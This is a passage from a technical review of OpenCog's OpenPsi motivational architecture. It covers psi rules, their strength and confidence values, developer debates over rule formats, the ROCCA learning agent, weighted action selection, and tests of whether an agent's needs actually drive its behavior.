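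This reverses the older order, in which appraisal comes first. In Mikeda and Goertzel's own summary of OpenPsi, the agent appraises an event's novelty, effort, risk and helpfulness to its goals, and this appraisal changes the modulators. Scherer's model also starts by evaluating an event. The reversal makes the agent easier to inspect, because a developer can see its modulator settings before any interpretation has affected them.

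The separation is probably not complete. The modulators can respond to a student's distress only if the distress has already changed the agent's needs. CompanionAgent therefore extracts signs of distress in its perception step, and later tags the situation as user distress in its appraisal step. This means the agent does some interpretation before the modulators are set. If the perception step wrongly detects distress, the agent will begin the appraisal already aroused and concerned, and may be more likely to repeat the mistake.

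The design also separates feelings from emotions. A feeling, such as concern or curiosity, names the combination of needs and modulators before the agent acts. An emotion labels how the action turned out, such as relief after the student calms down, and the agent uses it to learn which actions work in which situations. This departs from Psi theory, in which the combination of needs and modulators is itself the emotion. Mikeda and Goertzel say that feelings prepare the agent's decision, but none of their later formulas takes the feeling as an input. The formulas use the needs and modulators directly, and the feeling is a readable label for a developer or user.

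### Whether modulators leave the choice of goal alone

Mikeda and Goertzel call it crucial that needs determine what the agent pursues and modulators determine how. This is roughly right for most modulators. For example, a robot with a low resolution level still looks for food, but does so carelessly.

The selection threshold differs in that it can change which goal the robot pursues, even when its needs and urges stay the same. In the boulder example, the urge to build was 0.5, the urge to escape was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.2, so the robot ran. With a threshold of 0.4, escape would have needed an urge above 0.9, and the robot would have kept building in the boulder's path.

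The threshold creates no goals and changes no urges, so the separation can be defended, and Mikeda and Goertzel's claim that modulators do not "directly rewrite goals" remains true. In their design, focus also depends on the strength and urgency of the leading goal, so needs still have an indirect influence. But the threshold favors whichever goal the agent already has, so what the robot does depends on its recent history as well as its present needs. A developer who looked only at the urges would expect the robot to run, and would have to check the threshold to learn why it ignored the boulder.

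Arousal can have a similar effect in the 2026 design. It makes the agent rely more on a fast decision method that serves the most pressing need, and less on a slower one that weighs all its goals. An excited agent could therefore serve a different need from a calm agent with the same goals.

Focus might have less influence than its definition suggests. Mikeda and Goertzel's formula for scoring actions adds up the contributions of all the goals and contains no term for focus. The modulators feed into the earlier step that generates possible actions, but the design does not specify how focus would exclude actions that serve competing goals. Until a programmer decides that, the new design defines the selection threshold but gives it no fixed way to hold the agent to its current goal.

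## Rules that link a context and an action to a goal, and whether they were learned

A hungry virtual robot may have a strong energy goal, but the goal contains no information about food or eating. OpenPsi keeps that information in psi rules. A psi rule is an implication: if a certain context holds and the agent takes a certain action, the agent will tend to achieve a certain goal. The robot's eating rule might be "if food is nearby and I eat, my energy returns to its target range". In simplified OpenCog notation, it looks like this:

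```
Implication <0.8, 0.5>
    And
        food is nearby
        eat
    restore energy
```

"And" joins the context to the action, the last line is the goal, and the two numbers are the rule's truth value. Real rules are longer because the programmer must give the type of every Atom.

### What the two numbers assert

The strength, 0.8, is a conditional probability that estimates how often the robot restores its energy when food is nearby and it eats. The rule does not imply that food is nearby, which the software has to check, or that the robot should eat, which depends on its needs. It also does not cover what happens when the context is false.

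The confidence, 0.5, reflects the amount of evidence behind the strength. Geisweiller and Yusuf (2023), in *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*, treat a confidence c as equivalent to a number of observations:

observations = c × k / (1 − c)

In their example, k is 100. A confidence of 0.5 counts as 100 observations, so the eating rule is equivalent to a record of 80 successes in 100 attempts. A confidence of 0.1 counts as about 11 observations, and one of 0.9 counts as 900. A confidence of 1 would require infinitely many observations, so no later experience could change the strength. OpenPsi's test rules had a strength and a confidence of 1. That does no harm in a test, but if a developer copied those values into a robot's rules, the robot could not adjust the rules' strengths from experience.

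A plain implication also leaves out time. The rule would be the same whether eating restored the robot's energy at once or an hour later. Geisweiller preferred a "predictive" implication that includes the delay. In one of his examples from 2016, interacting with a face in front of the robot should achieve the rule's goal within 1 to 20 seconds, with strength 0.7 and confidence 0.8.

### Telling the action from the context

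A person reading the eating rule can see that eating is the action, but software cannot tell this from the order of the lines, because OpenCog treats "And" as an unordered set. The AtomSpace could return the rule with "eat" first and "food is nearby" second.

Vepstas (2016), in *OpenPsi review*, complained about this after using OpenPsi. Goertzel suggested putting the context in one inner group and the action in another, but Vepstas replied that the two groups would still be in no particular order. Geisweiller answered that the software could recognize the action by its Atom type. Vepstas accepted that this would work but found it inelegant, since the software would have to examine every item in the rule. At the time, it already did so to find the one labeled as an action.

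By 2019 OpenPsi relied on a private index, outside the AtomSpace, that recorded which part of each rule was the context, the action or the goal. According to Belayneh, the index saved OpenPsi from searching for these parts in every rule on every cycle. ferrouswheel (2019) found in *Change OpenPsi rule definition* that the index caused trouble for a program that switched between several AtomSpaces, because the index did not switch with them.

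The index also made information unavailable to the rest of OpenCog. *World Models* (2016), a draft on how OpenCog's robots represent themselves and their surroundings, argues that the learning and reasoning programs in effect have no access to anything stored outside the AtomSpace. A reasoning program that found the eating rule could not determine whether the rule meant eating when food is nearby or making food appear while eating.

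The developers considered several repairs. ferrouswheel first proposed an ordered list. Vepstas suggested OpenCog's ordered version of "And", but this produced an error, because it accepts only items that can be true or false and the action was not one. Geisweiller objected to the list because it has no logical meaning, and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), OpenCog's reasoning system, can only reason about rules that make logical sense. He proposed marking the action with an explicit "do":

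```
Implication <0.8, 0.5>
    And
        food is nearby
        Do
            eat
    restore energy
```

With the marker in place, the order no longer matters. Geisweiller took the idea from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, who uses "do" to distinguish doing something from observing it. A low barometer reading predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. A robot might notice that people smile whenever its arm is raised, because visitors lift the arm to pose for photographs. A rule with "do" describes what happens when the robot raises the arm itself, and the smiles of people posing are poor evidence of that.

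Belayneh agreed that the marker would identify the action but pointed out that the software would still have to take every rule apart on every cycle. He suggested attaching the context, action and goal to the rule as values, which would be fast and keep the information in the AtomSpace. The two proposals are compatible, since the marker would let a reasoning program interpret the rule and the values would make its parts quick to find. In the last comment, Vepstas repeated the original complaint that OpenPsi kept track of which part was which "while everyone else is kept in the dark", and the discussion ended without a decision.

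### Carrying values from the context into the action

Many useful rules contain a variable that the situation fills in, such as "if person X is in front of me, look at X". When Alice stands in front of the robot, matching the context gives X the value "Alice". The action must receive that value for the robot to look in the right direction.

OpenCog's ordinary rewriting rules do this in one step, because the pattern matcher finds a match and immediately builds the result from it. OpenPsi instead, as the developer leungmanhin explained to Vepstas, first evaluated the contexts of all the rules and gave each rule a weight, then picked a rule and triggered its action. By then, the match that produced "Alice" was over.

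The developers disagreed about whether an action in an OpenPsi rule could use the variables in its context. ferrouswheel understood that it could not, and called this a somewhat severe limitation. Vepstas expected that variables in a context would probably produce garbage. But leungmanhin recalled that the code saved the values and passed them to the action when needed, and Belayneh confirmed this. OpenPsi's test rules did not clarify the matter, because one of them had an action with a variable that appeared nowhere in the context, and a list of variables that included a constant. ferrouswheel had copied these oddities, assuming they meant something.

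Without working variables, a developer would need a separate rule for looking at each visitor, such as Alice or Bob. Geisweiller suggested a type of implication that declares its variables once for the whole rule, so that X is the same person in the context and the action. Belayneh replied that this would not store the value, so OpenPsi would still need code to keep "Alice" between the two stages. In the 2018 discussion that CICS-Oleg started, Vepstas had described a harder version of the problem: OpenPsi could not connect variables from one rule to the next in a sequence.

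### Crediting an action with every linked goal

OpenPsi's README file contained the assumption that if two rules have the same action but different goals, carrying out the action should achieve both goals, whichever rule the software selected. In *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect*, ferrouswheel objected that the same action can affect goals very differently in different contexts.

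Suppose a robot has two rules with the action "stretch out the right arm". One applies when a charging socket is in front of the robot, and its goal is to restore energy. The other applies when a visitor offers a hand, and its goal is affiliation. If the robot shakes a visitor's hand, then under the README's assumption it should also have restored its energy, although its battery is as low as before. Software that acted on this could abandon the search for a charger, or count the handshake as a success for the charging rule and raise that rule's strength.

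The implication has to include the context. The charging rule covers cases where there is a socket, and the robot can't conclude anything from it about cases where there isn't one. An action can help a goal in one context and harm it in another. For example, shouting protects a visitor who is about to step off a ledge but upsets one who is meditating.

The assumption is sometimes harmless. For example, a robot that asks a person the way to the charger can serve several needs at once. To allow for this, the software could credit an action only with goals whose rules have contexts that hold at the time. A more cautious version would measure each demand after the action and give credit only if the level had improved.

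ferrouswheel also asked whether the assumption was fundamental to Psi theory or whether someone had added it for a specific use. The reply left the question unanswered. The assumption has no obvious basis in Dörner's theory, whose units record the situation together with the action and its result.

### How the rules were supposed to be learned

OpenCog's designers did not expect people to write every rule. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel describes a mind as a system that recognizes patterns in itself and the world including, critically, patterns of which procedures achieve which goals in which contexts. A psi rule is a pattern of this kind, so on Goertzel's view an agent that depends on people for all its rules lacks an important part of intelligence.

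*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which examines several AGI designs, distinguishes two operations that CogPrime performs on such rules. Analysis estimates the probability that a given action in a given context will achieve the goal. Synthesis fills in a missing part of the rule. For example, a robot that has the goal of getting energy and has berries in front of it could look for an action that would achieve that goal, and a robot that can already eat could look for contexts in which eating would achieve it.

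PLN would derive new rules from old ones. For example, it could infer a rule about eating berries from the eating rule and the fact that berries are food. A pattern miner would search the record of past events for regularities, such as a rise in energy after each visit to a certain tree. MOSES, a program that evolves other programs by varying them and keeping the best, would find procedures that are hard to deduce, such as an efficient way to climb the tree. Goertzel recommends evolutionary methods like this for difficult cases and, for easier ones, simple hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the improvements.

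In this design, reinforcement updates the rules' truth values as the robot gains experience. The eating rule started with the equivalent of 80 successes in 100 attempts. If only 40 of the next 100 meals restored the robot's energy, the combined record would be 120 successes in 200. The rule's strength would fall to 0.6 because it had proved less reliable, and its confidence would rise to 0.67 because there would be more evidence.

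In their design for Hyperon, the successor to the original OpenCog software, Goertzel and colleagues still want reasoning to synthesize actions as well as select them.

### Rules that people wrote

The developers' discussions describe this learning as future work. In *OpenPsi review*, Vepstas wanted to apply mutation and genetic crossover to psi rules, and asked for a firmer rule format to make this possible. He also asked how a robot could learn a behavior such as raising an arm, waving and saying "you're welcome" after someone says something nice. The robot has to raise the arm before it waves, but it can talk at the same time, so the rule needs a compound action.

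Geisweiller answered, "We're not there yet, but yes definitely PLN, MOSES, pattern miner would do that." Vepstas disagreed with "not there yet", writing that the robot's behavior file had been full of such compound actions for almost a year. This was a fair point about the need to represent them, but developers had written the behaviors in the file, so it was no evidence of learning. Geisweiller also said that the system was not yet doing any temporal reasoning and that nobody had coded the rules for it. Without temporal reasoning, PLN could not work out that one event tends to follow another, which an agent has to learn about its actions.

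Developers wrote rules by hand at the time. *World Models* describes a prototype for the robot Eva in which such rules turned commands like "look left" into movements. Others linked more than a hundred English words to about fifteen facial animations, so that "perplexity" and "puzzlement" both produced a confused face. A small improvised program ran these rules, and the plan was to replace it with OpenPsi. The draft lists "learning vs. hand-crafting" as an open issue.

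New users got similar advice. Priya (2017), in *Setting Goals and Actions as OpenPsi Rules*, had a few facts about what people in China and America liked to eat, and asked how to set up OpenPsi to find out who eats chicken feet. Goertzel replied that it would be simplest to query the reasoning system directly. The alternative was to create a goal called "learn new things" and a psi rule under which finding someone who eats chicken would fulfill it. The agent might then learn something about people's diets, but the user would have written both the goal and the rule.

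For later robots, people wrote behavior rules in GHOST, which turned them into psi rules. Someone may have run an experiment on learning rules without publishing it, but Geisweiller thought in 2016 that the necessary parts were missing. Vepstas had specifically asked him about reasoning on psi rules.

### Rules imported from chatbot scripts

Most of the psi rules that Vepstas dealt with in 2016 came from chatbot scripts in AIML, a markup language that pairs patterns of words with replies. OpenCog's chat system contained almost 200,000 rules. In one that Vepstas gave as an example, the context is that the user has just said "I am an astronaut" and the topic is astronauts. The action is to ask which missions the user has been on and to record "astronaut" as both the user's job and the topic.

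This fits the form of a psi rule, but two of its parts carry little information. The goal is "AIML chat subsystem goal", which indicates where the rule came from rather than a state for the robot to reach. Taken literally, the strength of 1 and confidence of about 0.56 mean that asking about missions has always achieved the goal, on a fair amount of evidence. A chatbot script has no record of how past conversations went, so the numbers probably don't come from counting successes.

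Evaluating all 200,000 rules also took 15 minutes on Vepstas's laptop, far too long for one turn of a conversation. OpenCog avoided this by searching in reverse, starting from the words of the sentence and finding the patterns that fit them. Geisweiller thought the attention system should narrow down the rules, but Vepstas questioned how it could determine which ones to favor. An agent that had learned its rules from experience might be able to do this, because it could also have learned which rules tend to be useful together, but these rules were imported without any such history.

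In *Unbound variable*, mhatta (2018) describes using a program called aiml2psi to convert a script named "psychology" into 663 rules. OpenCog could not load them because they called a demand-defining function that no longer existed. Belayneh confirmed that OpenPsi had changed and that nobody had updated the chatbot module to match, and he was not sure anyone would. mhatta still thought the import would be "awesome" if it worked, even if it was at odds with the idea of AGI.

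Importing rules gave a robot many things to say with little work. But a human author had already decided which reply to give to each input, and the import only changed the format of the rules.

### ROCCA, an agent that learned its rules

In May 2020, OpenCog still lacked the temporal planning that learned rules would need. When a student asked about it in *Goal Planning*, a discussion started by qwerty mnbvc (2020), Goertzel replied that PLN worked but had trouble with scale, and that someone still had to build planning on top of it. Geisweiller and Hedra Yusuf then did so in ROCCA (Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent). They present it as a restart of earlier attempts, including OpenPsi and a project that taught virtual animals in the online world Second Life.

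ROCCA's rules have the same three parts as psi rules, plus a delay. Under each rule, an action taken in a given context leads to the goal after a set number of time steps, with a certain strength and confidence. The rules are in their own AtomSpace, where the agent can search for all rules that serve its current goal. The agent keeps only those whose contexts are true at that moment, which avoids the README's mistake of ignoring the context.

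The agent alternates between acting and learning. While acting, it records each observation and action with a timestamp. While learning, it runs the pattern miner on this record. If going right is regularly followed by reaching the right square, and going left by reaching the left square, the miner can find both patterns and the general pattern that going in a direction leads to the square in that direction.

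Mining works well for single actions. For sequences, the computing time and the number of observations the agent needs can both grow exponentially with length. Geisweiller and Yusuf consider the need for observations the worse problem, because faster computers do not make events in the world happen sooner. Some useful sequences may also never occur by chance. ROCCA therefore uses PLN to join short rules into longer ones, including rules for sequences it has never tried.

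They tested this in a simple Minecraft world with a house full of diamonds and a key somewhere nearby. The agent had to fetch the key, unlock the house and collect a diamond, for which it received a reward. It first acted at random for fifty cycles, then spent a few hours learning, then acted for another fifty cycles. The table shows one line of its reasoning.

| Context | Action | Result | Steps | Strength | Confidence |
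|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the house | Go to the key | Outside, holding the key | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Outside, holding the key | Go to the house | Inside the house | 1 | 0.833 | 0.007 |
| Outside the house | Go to the key, then the house | Inside the house | 2 | 0.833 | 0.007 |
| Outside the house | Go to the key, the house, then the diamonds | Reward | 3 | 0.833 | 0.005 |

PLN derived the third row by combining the first two, and the last by continuing in the same way. A strength of 0.833 would fit five successes in six attempts, and it is below 1 because actions sometimes fail. The confidences are tiny because the agent had made few observations. If k were 100, a confidence of 0.007 would correspond to less than one observation, so the experiment probably used a larger k than the example did.

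ROCCA chooses actions by Thompson sampling, which takes confidence into account. Suppose one action has strength 0.6 and confidence 0.9, and another has strength 0.7 and confidence 0.1. The second has a higher strength but little evidence behind it. ROCCA randomly draws a plausible success rate for each action and takes the action with the higher draw. The range it draws from is wide if confidence is low and narrow if confidence is high. With k at 100, it would pick the first action about a quarter of the time. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the agent explores less.

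The total reward was around 5 in the first fifty cycles. In the second fifty it was two to four times as high, depending on the random seed and other settings. The agent started with no knowledge of this world, so the learned rules are the most likely reason for the improvement. The task was very small, though. Geisweiller and Yusuf had replaced Minecraft's basic movements with ready-made actions such as "go to the key", and its raw perceptions with facts such as "holding the key", so the agent did not have to learn how to walk or what a key looks like. Geisweiller and Yusuf call the results preliminary and leave a rigorous evaluation to a later paper.

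OpenCog also designed ROCCA for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments for learning agents, and supplies a notebook for one of them, CartPole, in which the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. Geisweiller and Yusuf report reward figures only for Minecraft.

ROCCA did not use OpenPsi's demands. Geisweiller and Yusuf describe its decision-making as a simplified OpenPsi without the urges and modulators. It always selected the same goal, which was to gain a reward within a certain time. To give ROCCA a demand for energy, a developer would have to include the energy level in its observations and make the goal depend on that level. The miner and PLN would probably need little change, since they can learn rules for one goal as well as for another. In the Minecraft test, the agent had no needs that a diamond could satisfy, and collecting twenty diamonds did not change its goal.

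## How one action is chosen, and when needs affect the choice

An agent with many psi rules must choose one each time it acts. In June 2019, Man Hin Leung, an OpenCog developer who wrote as leungmanhin, described how OpenPsi did this, in a discussion of rule formats that ferrouswheel had started. The software tests the contexts of all the rules and gives each rule a weight. It then picks one at random, favoring those with higher weights, and carries out its action.

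According to Leung, the weight depended on at least four things: whether the rule's context holds, the rule's truth value, its short-term importance, and the urges of the goals that the rule could help to satisfy. Only the urges come directly from the agent's needs, and the list includes no modulators.

### From contexts to weights

In the simplest case, a context is either true or false, and a rule is excluded if its context is false. In 2016 the robot could already obey spoken commands such as "turn right". Vepstas wanted looser matching, so that it would obey even if the speech recognizer produced "gargle blarb turn right". A context would then fit to some degree, perhaps 0.5, and the software would need a way to combine several partly true conditions into one number. Goertzel replied that PLN had a rule of thumb for this.

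The order in which the software checks conditions affects how long the test takes. Goertzel and Belayneh discussed starting with the condition that is least often true. Goertzel compared this to searching a large collection of documents for "Belayneh", "Hong Kong" and "software". It is best to start with "Belayneh" because few documents contain the name, and the search can skip the rest. This order is not always fastest, since a rare condition may itself be slow to check.

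A context can also stop being true between the test and the action. In Geisweiller's example, the system records a sensation at 1:30:23 and two seconds later might still believe it, but with confidence 0.9 instead of 1. He remarked that an agent, like a person, often has to assume that the context will still hold when it acts.

Leung did not say how the software combined the four ingredients. Multiplying them is the simplest way to make a rule drop out if it fails completely on one count:

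weight = context fit × strength × short-term importance × urge

This formula is only an illustration, and the code may have combined the numbers differently. It also leaves out confidence, the second half of the truth value, because Leung did not explain its role.

Suppose a robot has a visitor in front of it and a charger nearby. Its greeting rule has strength 0.9, because greetings nearly always please people, but the robot has had plenty of company, so its urge for affiliation is only 0.2. Its charging rule has strength 0.5, because someone has often unplugged the charger, and its energy urge is 0.8. Both contexts hold fully and both rules have the same short-term importance, so those two factors make no difference. The greeting rule's weight is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the charging rule's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The charging rule has 0.40 of the total 0.58, so the software picks it about 69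 percent of the time.

If the affiliation urge stays at 0.2, the result depends on the energy urge as follows:

| Energy urge | Weight of the charging rule | Chance of charging | Chance of greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.36 | 0.18 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 69% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 74% | 26% |

A stronger urge makes the robot more likely to choose the charger, but even at the strongest possible urge it greets the visitor about a quarter of the time. If each action takes a second, this does little harm, because at an urge of 0.8 the chance of passing over the charger three times in a row is only about 3 percent. But if a greeting turns into a ten-minute conversation, choosing it once could leave the robot with an empty battery.

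Adding strength and urge instead of multiplying them would weaken the influence of need. The weights would be 1.1 and 1.3, so the robot would choose the charger only 54 percent of the time. A fully charged robot, with an energy urge of zero, would still go to the charger in almost a third of the draws. Multiplication avoids that, but when every need is within its target range, every weight is zero, and the developer has to decide what the robot does.

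Short-term importance can outweigh the needs. If the visitor is talking to the robot, the greeting rule might have an importance of 0.9 and the charging rule 0.3. The weights become 0.162 and 0.12, and the robot greets the visitor 57 percent of the time, although its needs are the same as before. This may be the right behavior, but explaining it requires looking at attention as well as urges.

The random draw gives weaker rules an occasional try, which is useful if the agent can learn from the results. In the same discussion, Geisweiller pointed out that OpenCog's rule engine, the program that applies PLN's rules of inference, used a specialized form of OpenPsi to choose its steps. The engine chose them by Thompson sampling, the method ROCCA later used, in which the randomness shrinks as evidence accumulates. With fixed weights, the randomness doesn't shrink, so the robot in the example would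 pick the greeting 31 percent of the time after a million observations, just as it did after ten.

### When needs drop out of the choice

Now suppose the charger is in another room, so only the greeting rule's context matches. The greeting rule is then the only one with any weight, and the software picks it every time, whether the energy urge is 0.1 or 1 and whether the affiliation urge is 0.2 or 0.02. Under the product formula, the only exception is an affiliation urge of exactly zero, which would leave no rule with any weight. The selector still multiplies by the urges, but the programmer's choice of contexts determines what the robot does.

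This can easily happen when a rule's context is precise, as in the astronaut rule from the chatbot scripts. Few other rules will match the sentence "I am an astronaut". The more precisely an author specifies when a line should be used, the less the selector has to decide.

Needs can have no effect on which rule is chosen, even when many rules match, if the rules all serve the same goal. Besides its general chat goal, the astronaut rule refers to an equally general "AIML chat demand", which the programmer assigned the number 0.97. Vepstas described the other imported rules as roughly similar. If they share that goal, they also share its urge, which multiplies all their weights equally and leaves the odds between them unchanged. For example, if two replies to a sentence have strengths of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are 0.72 and 0.40 with an urge of 0.8, and 0.09 and 0.05 with an urge of 0.1.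 In both cases the software picks the first reply 64 percent of the time. A stronger need to chat could make the robot talk instead of doing something else, but it could not affect what the robot said.

A goal with a fixed weight has a similar effect. It still influences the draw, but its influence never changes and reflects the developer's preferences instead of the robot's condition.

### Attention as a currency

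In *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) planned a larger role for needs in CogPrime. Each top-level goal corresponds to a demand, such as novelty or reward from teachers. The goal's short-term importance indicates how urgent it is, and is zero while the demand is within its target range. Its long-term importance stays high so that the software does not delete the idle goal from memory.

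Short-term importance works as a currency in this design. The software supplies it to the top-level goals, passes it from them to subgoals, and spends it on running procedures, which are the equivalent of the actions in psi rules. In one of the book's examples, a person named Bob tells the agent to do something. The agent has the goal of pleasing Bob and infers that doing what he asked would achieve it. The software therefore moves some of the currency held by "please Bob" to the new subgoal, and can then pass it on again or spend it on running a procedure.

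Before moving any money, the software issues a "request for service", a promise to transfer a certain amount from one goal to another. It can make the transfer when the subgoal needs the money, or withdraw the promise at any time. Suppose an energy goal has 100 units, and the robot could either find an electrical outlet or get a new battery. The software can promise 100 units to each of these subgoals. When it transfers the money to one, the other promise lapses. The robot therefore does not have to decide in advance which option is better.

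Some subgoals are parts of one plan instead of alternatives. To play fetch, for example, a robot has to get the ball and then deliver it. If the goal of playing fetch has 10 units of money, both subgoals receive a promise of payment. The promises can add up to more than 10 units, but the two subgoals together cannot claim more than 10.

Money also limits how much effort the agent can put into a goal. Each goal has estimates of how likely the agent is to achieve it, to what degree and with how much effort. A goal with more money can pay for more expensive procedures. A robot with a slightly low battery might only afford to check the outlets it remembers, while one with a nearly empty battery could pay for a long search.

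The software chooses goals by combining the promises they hold with how feasible they are. For each goal, it then looks for the procedure with the best balance of effort and probability of success, and adds it to a pool. Another component decides which procedures in the pool to run. In the example of the robot with the visitor, the software could give 80 units to energy and 20 to affiliation. If it multiplied these units by the chance of success, charging would score 40 and greeting 18. A selector that takes the highest score would then charge every time, instead of 69 percent of the time.

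The larger difference from Leung's cycle is when needs affect the choice. In the currency design, needs determine which goals have money before the software looks for a procedure, and a goal without money cannot pay for one. In Leung's account, the software starts from all the rules, and need is one of several factors in the weight. Even so, Goertzel and colleagues expected much of CogPrime's activity to be spontaneous, with no explicit goal behind it.

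### What was built of the currency design

OpenCog's developers did build the part that spreads importance among Atoms. OpenCog lists the attention system among the packages that users had to install to run the main repository. The 2013 book also reports experiments with it, in which researchers added noise to patterns of 16 to 400 nodes and tested whether attention would settle on the nodes of the original pattern. Adding another learning method reduced the errors in every trial except one with few nodes and little noise. These experiments tested attention as a kind of memory and involved no needs, goals or actions, so they do not show that goals could drive behavior by passing importance to actions.

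The evidence on goals suggests that much less of that part existed. When Goertzel answered Priya's question about chicken feet in January 2017, he also suggested writing a loop that would repeatedly add short-term importance to the relevant Atom. The loop should not have been necessary if goals passed importance to their subgoals automatically. In 2016 Geisweiller described how the system could use reasoning to estimate whether an action would achieve its goal, but added that "for now the action selection is simpler." In May 2020 Goertzel told qwerty mnbvc that OpenPsi handled basic selection by goal, context and procedure but could plan only at a trivial level.

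Developers had therefore built the last step, picking a rule that fits the context and serves a goal. Leung's list shows that the software also read the rule's short-term importance at this step. None of these accounts describes unmet needs as the source of that importance, which could also have come from the words in a conversation or from a value that a programmer set.

Running both systems together would have counted the needs twice. If the importance of each rule in the example had come from its goal's urge, the greeting rule's weight would have been 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 and the charging rule's 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The robot would then have chosen the charger 90 percent of the time. This might be an improvement, since a strong need would determine the action more reliably, but a developer would want the double counting to be deliberate.

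### Whether modulators reached the choice

In the currency design, modulators influence actions by transferring currency. Activation would give extra currency in each cycle to certain procedures, such as those that involve physical movement or finish quickly. A highly activated robot would therefore be more likely to jump out of a boulder's way than to think about where it will roll.

The selection threshold would work by paying a bonus to whichever goals were richest in the previous cycle. Suppose the goal of building steps has 50 units and the goal of escaping from the boulder has 80. A bonus of 20 brings the building goal to 70, and the robot runs. A bonus of 40 brings it to 90, and the robot keeps building. For a single cycle, this works like a threshold. But the software pays the bonus every cycle, so a goal that stays rich and spends little could accumulate money until hardly anything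 could displace it. A threshold defined as a fixed margin does not have that problem.

Activation could also influence reasoning. When PLN searches for an answer, it can rank candidates by strength × confidence. Goertzel and colleagues propose a more flexible version:

score = strength^p × confidence^(2 − p)

With p at 1, strength and confidence count equally. Strength matters more as p approaches 2, and confidence matters more as p approaches 0. Suppose one conclusion has strength 0.9 and confidence 0.1, and another has strength 0.5 and confidence 0.8. With p at 1, they score 0.09 and 0.40, so the system prefers the one with higher confidence. With p at 1.8, they score 0.52 and 0.27, so it prefers the one with higher strength. Since activation would affect p, a change in activation could lead an agent to reach a different conclusion and act on it, even if its goals and evidence stayed the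 same.

These were proposals. In the discussion that CICS-Oleg started, Vepstas said that rule selection and psychology were tangled together, while Belayneh said that the code already kept them apart. Whether the modulators in OpenPsi's code had any comparable effect depends partly on which of them was right.

If Belayneh was right, the selector could run without the modulators. The modulators could then affect the choice only by changing something the selector reads, such as an urge, a rule's importance or a fact in a context. For example, a developer could write a rule whose context is "activation is above 0.7" and whose action is to speak faster. Without such a connection, raising activation from its minimum to its maximum would not change the weights.

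If Vepstas was right, the selector depended on the psychological module, so the modulators may have affected the choice in undocumented ways. That would be the more encouraging possibility for someone who wants an agent with motives, although Vepstas meant it as a complaint. But a dependency in the code does not prove that the module influenced the selector's choices, because a program may load a module and never use its results, or may fail to start without it for some trivial reason.

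They may also have been talking about different versions. In November 2018, Vepstas said the tangled part was the one he remembered from when he worked on the code. Running the selector without the psychological module, "dynamics", would have settled the matter, but he did not report trying it.

Leung's account from the following June fits Belayneh's description better, since it includes urges but no modulators, though Leung said "at least", so the list may be incomplete. On a mailing list in April 2019, Vepstas again called the implementation a tangle of rule selection and theories of psychology. Geisweiller, in a reply signed Nil (2019), mainly distinguished OpenPsi from the rule engine, but he also defined OpenPsi as "an action selection mechanism to fulfill urges and create plans". Under this definition, urges are the reason for having a selector, and a version without them would be unfinished.

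A comment in *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* takes the opposite view, that selecting rules is a classic problem of mathematical optimization, which developers could solve with or without a theory of psychology. Each view suits some applications. A robot that has to find the shortest sequence of arm movements doesn't need hunger, but a game character without needs has no reason to move its arms. What governed an agent's behavior therefore depends on which approach its developers chose.

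### Three tests of whether needs govern behavior

The cases above show that an agent can have demands, urges and modulators that make no difference to what it does. To find out whether a motivational system governs an agent's behavior, a developer can check three things:

1. The system runs in the control loop, so that the software reads its variables each time it selects an action.
2. Changing a demand's level, while everything else stays the same, changes what the agent does or how often it does it.
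3. The rules leave the agent real alternatives, meaning that in ordinary use several rules serving different demands often apply at once.

The table applies these tests to four simple robots.

| Robot | In the control loop? | Does changing a demand change the action? | Real alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its energy urge on a screen while a fixed script picks its actions | No | No | No |
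| Has contexts so narrow that only one rule ever matches | Yes | No | No |
| Chooses among 200 replies that all serve one chat goal | Yes | No | No |
| Has greeting and charging rules that often both apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test for alternatives counts demands as well as rules because many rules can serve the same demand, as with the robot's 200 replies.

Changing a demand is the most direct test. If an agent passes it in some situation, its needs must have been in the control loop and it must have had an alternative available. If changing a demand has no effect, the other two tests help the developer find the reason, which could be a disconnected module or contexts that are too narrow. They also guard against generalizing from a convenient demonstration. A developer can always place a robot between a charger and a visitor and show that its battery level affects its choice, but this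 is little evidence that needs affect the choices of a robot that spends its working day in situations where only one rule applies.

OpenPsi draws rules at random, so a single trial of this test proves almost nothing. In the earlier example, a robot with an energy urge of 0.1 would choose the charger in about 22 of 100 trials, and one with an urge of 0.8 in about 69. The developer therefore has to repeat each setting many times, keeping the visitor, the charger and each rule's short-term importance the same.

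A demand can also change an action without involving the urges. Suppose a robot has a rule that says "if the battery is below 20 percent and a charger is nearby, go to the charger", and no other rule applies then. Lowering the battery level changes what the robot does, but only because the level is part of the rule's context, as it would be in an ordinary program with no theory of motivation. To check whether the urges matter, the developer can set them all to the same constant and repeat the trials. If the robot behaves as before, the urges had no effect on its actions.

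The results also give a rough estimate of how often needs change the robot's action. Suppose the greeting and charging rules both apply in 100 of every 1,000 cycles, and only one rule applies in the rest. Raising the energy urge from 0.1 to 0.8 increases the chance of charging by 47 percentage points in those 100 cycles, so it changes about 47 actions in 1,000. The robot's rules therefore determine nearly all of its behavior, though its needs have some effect. The effect of needs could be larger over a longer period, because one trip to the charger changes the situations the robot meets next.

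In a related requirement, Mikeda and Goertzel's 2026 paper says that an agent's motivational state must consist of "explicit persistent variables that causally constrain action selection", which the agent updates by learning from outcomes. They contrast this with an agent that only produces text about its motives. A chatbot that writes "I feel lonely" may have no variable for affiliation, or may have one that is unrelated to the sentence.

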